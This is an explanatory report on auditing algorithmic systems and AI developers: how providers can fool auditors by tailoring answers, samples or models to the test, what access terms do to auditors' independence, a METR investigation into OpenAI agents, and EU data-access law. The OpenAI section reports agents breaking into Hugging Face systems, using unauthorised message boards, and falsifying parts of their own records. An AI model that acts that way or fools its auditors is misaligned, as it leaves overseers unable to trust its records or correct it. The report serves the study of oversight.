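Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by testing cars on the road, as Krisher and Daly (2015) reported for the Associated Press. Regulators then investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the deception, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a release by California's air regulator, CARB. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

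The EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it would add tests under conditions drivers might meet in normal use. An EPA official refused to describe the new tests and said of the manufacturers, "They don't need to know" (Good Morning America's *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*).

### Cleaning up the search results

A provider can also improve only the part of its system that the auditor examines. In 2024, Japanese regulators judged Meta's efforts against scams partly by searching its Ad Library, a public database of adverts on Facebook and Instagram. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), uses internal documents to describe Meta's response. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam adverts. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent, so that "regulators,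 investigators, and journalists" would not find them. By the end of the campaign, the searches had found no such adverts for four days. Meta then drew up keyword lists for other countries to mimic regulators' searches there.

Meta's spokesman said the deletions were not misleading, because the company removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a reasonable defence of each deletion, but the searches no longer showed how common scams were. Suppose 1,000 scam adverts are running and 200 of them contain words that regulators search for. Deleting those 200 removes only 20% of the scams, but the regulators' searches then find none. An auditor who sampled adverts at random from the whole library would still find the remaining scams in proportion to their share of it.

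### Choosing a favourable sample

Suppose a hiring tool accepts 30% of women and 50% of men. The impact ratio is 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule. The company sends the auditor the records of 200 women and 200 men, including 74 women and 90 men whom the tool accepted. The ratio in this sample is 0.82, which passes. All 400 records are genuine, so checking them one by one would not expose the problem. The sample is misleading because a fair one would have contained about 60 accepted women and 100 accepted men.

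*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a provider could manipulate the sample it submitted before a regulator noticed. It assumed that the regulator could use seven statistical tests to compare the sample with the full dataset, and that the provider knew which tests. The provider could draw many samples and submit the one with the best ratio that passed every test.

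| Dataset | True impact ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

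In three of the seven datasets, the provider could turn a fail into a pass. Two of these had ratios fairly close to 0.8 to begin with. In the third, on bank fraud, only about 1% of people had a positive outcome, so changing a few records moved the ratio a long way. The violations in the other four datasets were too large to hide.

Lafargue and colleagues recommend using larger samples, which make deception harder, and running several tests at once. They also advise against letting the provider choose the sample freely. A regulator that has the full dataset can draw the sample itself, which would prevent the provider from selecting a misleading one. An auditor who has only the sample can't run any of the seven tests, and the tests wouldn't help if the provider had altered the full dataset first.

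### Giving the auditor different answers

A provider may be able to recognise an auditor's queries and change the model's answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues studied the worst case, in which the provider receives all the queries at once and knows that they come from the auditor. The provider works out the model's real answers, then changes as few as possible to close the gap between the two groups. Methods developers use to make models fairer do this well.

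An auditor can guard against misleading answers by independently knowing some of the right ones. If a model moderates posts, the auditor can include posts that it should clearly allow and count the wrong answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this fails if the provider knows what the auditor will accept as plausible. As long as some plausible set of answers is also fair, the provider can give that set. A public test dataset therefore offers no protection against a dishonest provider.

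Even a secret dataset works well only for easy tasks. Suppose the provider has to change 10% of its answers to look fair, and most of the changed answers are wrong. The extra errors will stand out if good models make mistakes 3% of the time, but they may go unnoticed if good models make mistakes 20% of the time, because the auditor then has to tolerate many errors.

In experiments on photographs and employment records, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the auditor had between 100 and 5,000 labelled examples, the gap that a provider could hide shrank to zero in only one of four settings, where the model had to tell whether a person in a photograph was smiling. The method assumes that an honest provider's model would agree well with the auditor's labels. If those labels show no gap between the groups, the method can't detect the manipulation, because closing the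 gap brings the model's answers closer to the labels.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an auditor who has only the outputs of one interface, controlled by the provider, cannot expose answers that the provider has altered consistently to pass the test, however many queries the auditor makes. Goyal and colleagues likewise found that an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could not tell when a developer had substituted one person's answer for another's.

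### Switching models after the audit

A provider could also answer every query honestly and replace the model after the auditor leaves. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the new model must repeat the old answers to the auditor's queries, since the auditor could ask them again. It calculates how much the gap between two groups could still change.

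Let *a* and *b* be the shares of the two groups that the auditor has asked about. If the model is flexible enough to give any combination of answers, the possible gaps cover a range of

2 − (*a* + *b*).

Suppose there are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the auditor has asked about 100 of each and found equal acceptance rates. The new model could accept all the remaining women and reject all the remaining men, a gap of 90 percentage points, or do the reverse. The possible gaps therefore span 180 points, or 1.8. Choosing the queries cleverly works no better than sampling at random, because the answer for one person doesn't help predict the answer for anyone else.

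Simpler models are easier to audit. In a linear model, which adds up a weighted score for each person, the answers for some people limit the possible answers for others. On two larger datasets, on income and reoffending, an audit of 10% of the records left linear models little room to change, but some models built from decision trees could still change over almost the full range of 2 on the income data. On a third dataset, of only 395 students, even simple models were flexible enough to be hard to audit.

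These figures describe what an audit can rule out, not what a provider is likely to do. A company is unlikely to accept every woman and reject every man, because that would soon cause it other problems. But Godinot and colleagues' result means that passing an audit is weak evidence of how a flexible model will behave after the day of the test.

Repeating the audit helps if the auditor asks about new people, chosen at random, because the provider prepared the replacement model's answers only for the people already asked about. The new queries should also look like ordinary use, for instance by coming from sock puppets. Otherwise, the provider can switch the audited model back on. Surprising the provider is difficult in practice because, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues point out, regulators usually have to announce an audit. It is even harder when the audit takes place in a secure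 room that the provider monitors.

### Comparing two sources

An auditor can check a provider's official interface against what users see. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues worked out how to do this even when the two sources don't match perfectly. In their example, the official interface gives each applicant's gender, but the public one shows only a name. The auditor guesses gender from the name with 94.2% accuracy.

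An honest provider will therefore still produce some mismatches, about 7 in 127 comparisons. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 5%, the auditor should raise the alarm only if there are more than 12. In a simulation, the true impact ratio was 0.24, and the provider reversed about a third of the rejections of women to appear fair. The researchers report a 70% chance of catching it with 127 comparisons and near certainty with about 340. (The 70% looks too low. With these inputs, their formula predicts about 43 mismatches, far above the threshold.)

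The provider must not influence the auditor's estimate of how accurate the matching is. If it persuaded the auditor that guesses from names were right only 66% of the time, 43 mismatches in 127 would look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore want auditors to estimate the accuracy from outside sources, such as a census. Their method also assumes that the provider doesn't recognise the auditor on the public site and manipulate the site too.

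### A spot-check of 300 records

Comparing supplied records with outside copies takes less data than one might expect. Suppose a provider has altered 1% of its records. The auditor picks 300 at random and compares each with a reliable copy, such as one saved by a volunteer's browser. The chance of finding at least one mismatch is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

This holds for any dataset much larger than the sample. As with scraping, rarer faults take more checks. If the provider altered only 0.1% of the records, the auditor would need about 3,000 comparisons for the same 95% chance.

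The calculation depends on the outside copies being correct. If 1% of the copies are wrong, an honest provider will produce about three mismatches in 300. The auditor should then suspect the provider only if there are at least seven, and the chance of catching the dishonest provider falls from 95% to about 39%. The auditor can recover some of this loss by looking at the mismatches individually, for example to see whether they all make the provider look better.

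The number of volunteers also matters, as does the number of accounts in a sock-puppet audit. Suppose the provider altered every record belonging to 1% of users, and the auditor's 300 records come from ten volunteers. The chance of including an affected user is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If the provider knows who the volunteers are, it can reduce that chance to zero by leaving their records unaltered.

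An auditor can't find missing records by checking only the ones the provider supplied, so the auditor should also search the provider's data for posts that volunteers saw, as researchers did with TikTok's Research API. If 1% of posts are missing at random, 300 lookups have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing post. A gap or mismatch gives the auditor something specific to ask about, though it doesn't prove deceit.

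### Cryptographic proofs

A provider may refuse to hand over a model because it is a trade secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the provider prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a system for auditing this way:

1. The provider publishes a *commitment* to its training data and the model's weights. This can be a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which in practice nobody can match with a different file. The provider also proves that training on this data produced these weights.
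2. The auditor specifies a test, such as a comparison of acceptance rates.
3. The provider runs the test on the hidden model and data, and returns the result with a proof that it did so correctly.
4. Anyone can check the proof later.

In the same way, a provider can prove that the committed model gave a particular output for a particular input. This would improve on publishing source code because, as Bekavac and Mayer note, outsiders can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

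A provider can mislead its auditor if it sees the test data before making its commitment. It can then prepare a model or training data to suit the test data, and every later proof will still be valid. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier works with formal security guarantees. Most either didn't specify when the provider sees the test data or assumed the provider's model or training data was trustworthy. Public test datasets have the same weakness, since the provider can study them in advance.

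Even with the right order, the proof covers only the data in the test. It doesn't show that the model would treat other people equally, or that the records in the committed dataset are true. A feed's provider could prove that its ranking model scored 1,000 posts correctly without disclosing the posts it had removed beforehand.

A proof about the committed model does not show that users get that model. Volkswagen could have truthfully proved that its cars passed the laboratory emissions test, even though they emitted more on the road. The provider could attach a proof to every answer it gives the public, but someone would still have to collect those answers from real users and check them against the commitment.

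An auditor with generous access therefore still needs some data collected independently of the provider. A few hundred well-chosen records can test a dataset of millions, and they are most useful if the provider doesn't know which ones they are. If a platform opens an official interface while blocking every scraper and browser extension, auditors get more data but lose their best means of checking it.

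## What conditions come with permission, and what do they do to independence?

An auditor who wants a provider's records, staff or models usually has to sign an agreement first. Its terms affect both what the auditor can find and what the public hears about it. These matter most:

- *Selection and payment.* An auditor whom the provider chose and pays has a reason to keep the provider happy.
- *Scope.* The agreement sets the questions, the dates and the systems the auditor may examine. In the Meta election studies, for example, the academics controlled the text but not the range of experiments.
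- *Duration.* A short visit limits how many leads the auditor can follow, and there may be no second visit to check a doubtful result.
- *Confidentiality.* A secrecy clause may cover only the evidence, or the conclusions too.
- *Review before publication.* A provider that reads the draft can correct mistakes, as pymetrics could, but it can also press for a softer tone.
- *Redaction.* A right to remove customer data leaves the auditor much freer than a right to remove anything that isn't already public.
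- *Reporting a refusal.* The auditor may or may not be free to tell readers that the provider withheld something or pulled out.

The right to report a refusal limits the damage from the other terms, because readers can allow for a gap they know about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which the evaluation group gave companies a "silent exit option". Suppose ten companies join a scheme that lets them leave without public notice. Three have serious problems, and two of those three leave. Readers then see serious problems in one of eight reports (12.5%), although the true share is 30%.

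### Why providers set conditions

Some of what auditors ask to see would be valuable to a competitor. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples, and adds that other details could help malicious actors. Records of what people typed into a chatbot or saw in a feed contain private facts about people who never agreed to an audit. AI companies also fear theft of the model itself, because its weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safety filters.

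Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort these fears into an "Access–Risk Matrix". Their report, for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and the security field. One side of the matrix lists six types of access, ranging from queries to the model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. The other lists seven risks:

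- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its abilities without copying it;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing its safety measures;
- accidental exposure of information;
- stolen logins or keys;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues give each combination a rough severity rating. They then match the risks with technical, procedural or contractual protections, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide them.

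A company can match its precautions to the access it grants. An evaluator who can only send queries can't copy the weights, but might collect enough answers to train an imitation. Limiting the number of queries could prevent that. An evaluator who can change the model's parameters could disable its safety controls, so the company might provide a separate copy for the test.

The ratings reflect expert judgement, and Google supported the project. All seven risks concern access that goes wrong. The matrix omits harm that nobody notices because the auditor saw too little, although Hurel and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the report that tight restrictions can stifle research. The matrix is therefore more useful for making access safe than for deciding how much access to grant.

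A contract that promised "AL1 access" without listing what it covered could also leave the two sides expecting different things, because papers define the label differently. Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt and the model's written reasoning at AL1. Hurel and colleagues adopt Charnock's three access levels but place the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning at AL2.

Attackers target evaluators. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 someone stole a key it used to query public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake, but METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The March theft would have been far more dangerous if the key had opened an unreleased model without safety training.

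Providers can reduce these risks without refusing access:

- *On-site work* keeps the evidence on the company's premises and equipment. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict secrecy agreement.
- *Restricted interfaces* let the auditor run approved analyses without downloading the model or the data.
- *Secure computing environments*, like those Meta and TikTok offer researchers, allow more flexible analysis, but the provider checks what leaves them.

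Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise information too sensitive to share directly. That would protect secrets well, but the auditor would need a way to check that the summary left out nothing important.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who was under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms in unusual detail.

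METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. This was a fair question, since an estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. Its answer was also the most likely of the seven to shift some of the blame away from OpenAI.

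METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could publish an outline of the scope and terms, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

The original plan was for a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the evidence improved each time:

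| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | A better picture, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | A nearly complete record for the agreed dates |

The investigators estimated for themselves how much was missing from the transcripts. The agents had communicated through a shared message board, and OpenAI had supplied its contents separately. On the second visit, the team drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. A sample of 15 is too small for a precise estimate, but OpenAI repeated the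 test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

The gap came from how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. Its staff had searched for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. For the third visit, they searched for any agent that had used the message board, a simpler rule close to one the investigators had proposed. The investigators could then trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their files.

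OpenAI's help and the investigators' ability to test the data it supplied were both essential here. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because collecting more would take too long. It supplied the fuller set after their test showed how much was missing.

The extra data changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public would not have learned this from it.

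An external audit could have found very little of this, because the evidence was in agents' private reasoning and on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI published its own account on the same day. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, says that the company's account left the most important questions unanswered and that the outsiders' report was far more revealing.

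### What the terms left out

The agreement excluded several questions that would matter to anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either because both fell outside the investigation's dates. They also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, or search the company's systems themselves. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth but did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

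Working on site caused smaller problems. The investigators wrote much of their report after leaving the building, when they could no longer open the transcripts. They describe an agent that apparently decided to sacrifice its own task for the others, but say they couldn't confirm whether it did.

OpenAI sent back comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August. The investigators corrected errors and also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Their private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they point out in the text.

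The amount of evidence made the team dependent on OpenAI in a less obvious way. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that the investigators warned this could weaken their work. The model overlooked data and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read. The team didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule out that it had.

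Using OpenAI's model also gave the company control over how fast the investigators could work. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute at their request. A less helpful provider could have cut the analysis short by leaving the limit unchanged, without explicitly refusing anything. The team could have avoided this by using another company's model, but only if OpenAI had allowed its confidential transcripts to be sent outside the company.

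### Keeping companies willing

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies. They knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after a serious incident. This influenced judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims.

METR similarly admitted that in its earlier pilot it challenged few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though these would have helped readers who want to know which company is the most careless.

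METR deserves credit for such admissions. Readers can infer from them which way the reports are likely to lean, but not which sentences METR softened or by how much. METR argues that a somewhat gentler report is better than none, and the OpenAI case supports this, since the published findings were unflattering. The argument gets weaker if every company learns to expect gentle treatment.

METR has also publicly disagreed with a host. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models it covered was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

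A companion study shows what redaction can do even when the auditor is allowed to disclose it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

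METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible reason, especially for a study of how to speed up AI research. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know that the gap exists, but they still have to take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

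### Audit-washing

*Audit-washing* means using a weak audit to reassure people. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) comes close to making this charge against Anthropic's plan to give METR long-term access. SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is not independent and has no power that Anthropic can't take away, and that presenting it as a real check on the company therefore looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

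METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in the same building as some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned with AI risk.

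METR says that it is funded by donations and that its conflict-of-interest policy requires it to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. It also accepts access and computing credits from the companies. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR meets the financial part of that standard better than the operational part, because it can't do this work without the companies' help.

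An honest audit can still become audit-washing if the provider cites it as evidence for something the auditor didn't test. For example, OpenAI would be audit-washing if it cited the Hugging Face investigation as proof that its safeguards work, because the agreement excluded that question. Readers can often detect this by comparing the provider's claim with the audit's scope, if the scope is public.

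SE Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement even if METR hired more people and moved to another building.

### Auditors chosen or paid by someone else

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone to account, and that much depends on the institutions around them, including how auditors get their work and funding.

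Providers may shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose a system should fail, and each auditor has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. A provider that can secretly try five auditors has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8^5). If somebody else picks a single auditor, the chance stays at 20%. Publishing every result, including failures, would also reveal that the provider had tried several auditors.

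Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Having someone other than the company pay the auditor would help, but it would not remove the pressure that METR describes. METR took no fee from OpenAI and still worried about being too harsh, because the companies decide whether it gets access again. Whoever chooses the auditor would also need the power to secure access. Governments could have that power, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that they should be the only source of oversight, because they may lack the expertise and speed. Political influence is also a risk. And if only a handful of groups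 can audit the most advanced models, choosing among them at random will do little to make them more independent.

Disclosing the terms of access is easier and could start at once. Wijk and colleagues' report mentions redactions on its first page and later explains who chose the dates, who supplied the data and what the team could not do. Readers can use these details to judge the findings even if they don't trust METR. But disclosure doesn't restore missing evidence. To address that, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. A regulator could then check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion.

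### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to state how much confidence they justify. Their four *AI Assurance Levels* depend on how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavier reliance on information from the company; conclusions mainly about particular systems | The best of existing practice, and the recommended minimum |
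| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it would be to reach the top level. OpenAI told the team that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. To rule out deception, they would have needed to check the transcripts against OpenAI's systems, which they had no permission to search.

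A level could make audit-washing harder, because a company with an AAL-1 audit could not credibly claim that outsiders had ruled out deception. Companies could also advertise their level without explaining what the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and propose an official body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which carry out such assessments and would probably gain from more demand for them.

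### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for long periods, which addresses the problem of short visits. Anthropic's agreement with METR also gives the evaluators better terms for publication. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) quotes the company as saying it can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design.

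The table compares these terms with those of METR's two earlier projects.

| | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Embedded team, announced October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days | 11 weeks | Ongoing |
| Contact with staff | Nine researchers | About 15 interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| What the provider may redact | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms in outline | Any non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance |
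| What METR may say about redactions | Whether important ones remain unexplained | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | Whether it thinks they were justified |

The narrower right to redact may be the most valuable change. In the 11-week study, Anthropic could remove evidence that would help competitors. Under the new terms, each redaction must fit an agreed category, and METR can tell the public if it considers a redaction unjustified. A category such as "model design" could still cover a lot of evidence if Anthropic interprets it broadly.

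Long access can also weaken evaluators' independence. Evaluators who spend months beside a company's staff will understand its systems better, but they may come to share its assumptions and find it awkward to criticise people they know. Brundage and colleagues' waiting periods would help with evaluators who hope for a job at the company, but not with ordinary friendships. Rotating the evaluators would help with friendships, though each new team would need time to learn the systems.

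Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar daily access but lacks the examiners' authority. A bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes a report, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily.

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors show how a voluntary promise can weaken. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord, a pledge by AI companies to work with independent evaluators. Altman had also promised employee-level access, a stronger commitment that nobody outside the company could enforce. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's claim may be true, but points out that its announcement didn't mention Altman's promise.

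## What happens when the law requires access?

Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and Meta was free to refuse data that its academic partners requested for the 2020 election studies. When the law requires access, a provider can no longer turn auditors away because it dislikes them or their question, and it risks a fine if it tries. But the provider still holds the data and knows much better than any auditor or regulator what data there is to request.

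The most ambitious law of this kind is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Reddit and Roblox to the services these rules cover, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

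The DSA opens four routes into a platform:

| Route | Who gets access | To what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40(12) | Researchers independent of commercial interests | Data that is public on the platform | The platform, at least at first |
| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers at research organisations | Non-public data | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
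| Article 40(1) and (3), and investigations | The Commission and national regulators | Internal data, documents and explanations of algorithms | The regulator |
| Article 37 | An audit firm, every year | Whatever it needs to check compliance with the DSA | The law sets the scope; the platform picks and pays the firm |

### Public data and the fine against X

Article 40(12) has applied since 2023. Researchers must disclose their funding, keep the data secure and take only what they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections. Researchers apply to the platform they want to study, which is the first to judge whether they qualify.

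In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, of which €40 million was for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the evidence. For the first five months X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X mentioned only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. It often asked applicants for more detail on one point and then rejected them on another.

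A low acceptance rate could simply mean that most applicants didn't qualify. But the Commission also found that X was applying the wrong tests, and its decision settles several points that researchers had worried about:

- Access must be free.
- Researchers don't need a university post, and they don't have to live in the EU.
- A study can collect posts about elections worldwide if that helps explain a risk to elections in the EU.
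- A platform's terms can't forbid qualifying researchers to scrape public data.

X could hardly plead confidentiality, since it was selling equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

The Commission reads Article 40(12) as letting researchers scrape without asking first, because waiting for permission could cause the "undue delay" that the article prohibits. That goes further than any American safe harbour for algorithm auditors. But X may still detect and block the scraper, and the researchers would then have to show that they qualify. The Commission's reading also wouldn't bind an American court in a case like X's suit against CCDH.

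X has agreed to screen applications faster, provide data free of charge and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). It has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes, and an outside audit will follow. The board of national regulators had judged X's plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points that X must consider.

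Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, doubt that X's promised changes will be enough. X promises "appropriate volumes of data", which nobody has defined. The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible" data either, and Meta has changed its own definition three times since launching its research tool. X could approve every applicant within days and still supply records with gaps like those researchers found at Meta and TikTok. Bekavac and Palmieri want the outside auditor to compare the data X supplies with what users see, instead of checking only that an application form exists.

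Researchers can also go to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, applied to X for data access to study risks around Hungary's 2026 elections, and X rejected the application. A Berlin court decided in December 2025 that it had no jurisdiction. On appeal, the group won an order on 17 February 2026 that gave it access without quota limits until 30 June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). It had asked for access from 1 January, so the dispute took up 47 of the 181 days. After the ruling, the group could still collect older posts, except those that users or X had already deleted.

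Enforcement against other platforms has been slower. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta were also failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta has since settled another part of its case. Its commitments, which became binding on 30 November 2026, concern how users report posts and appeal against moderation (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The release doesn't mention researchers, so the data access finding against Meta appears to be unresolved, as does the one against TikTok.

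### How a vetted-researcher request works

The non-public data covered by Article 40(4) could fill many of the gaps that external audits leave. An auditor who suspects a feed of favouring one party could ask for the candidate posts that the feed didn't show, and for their scores. The EU's detailed rules for the scheme also mention data on personalised recommendations and the results of a platform's A/B tests.

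Researchers have been able to apply since the end of October 2025. A request goes through these stages:

1. *Finding out what exists.* Platforms should publish a catalogue of their data. It doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can request data that isn't in it.
2. *Applying.* The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The home regulator can only give an initial opinion.
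3. *Vetting.* The regulator in the platform's country checks the application against seven criteria.
4. *The reasoned request.* Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the platform a formal request for the data or tells the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.
5. *The platform's reply.* The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that handing the data over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
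6. *The decision on changes.* The regulator has another 15 days to decide. The platform can propose mediation, but the regulator doesn't have to take part or accept the outcome.
7. *Delivery.* The researcher receives the data through a file transfer or an interface, or analyses it in a secure environment run by the platform or a third party.

The Irish regulator's page, Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, summarises the seven criteria. Applicants must show that they:

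- belong to a research organisation;
- are independent of commercial interests;
- have disclosed who funds the research;
- can keep the data secure and confidential;
- need this data, for this length of time, for their purpose;
- will study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them;
- will publish their results free of charge.

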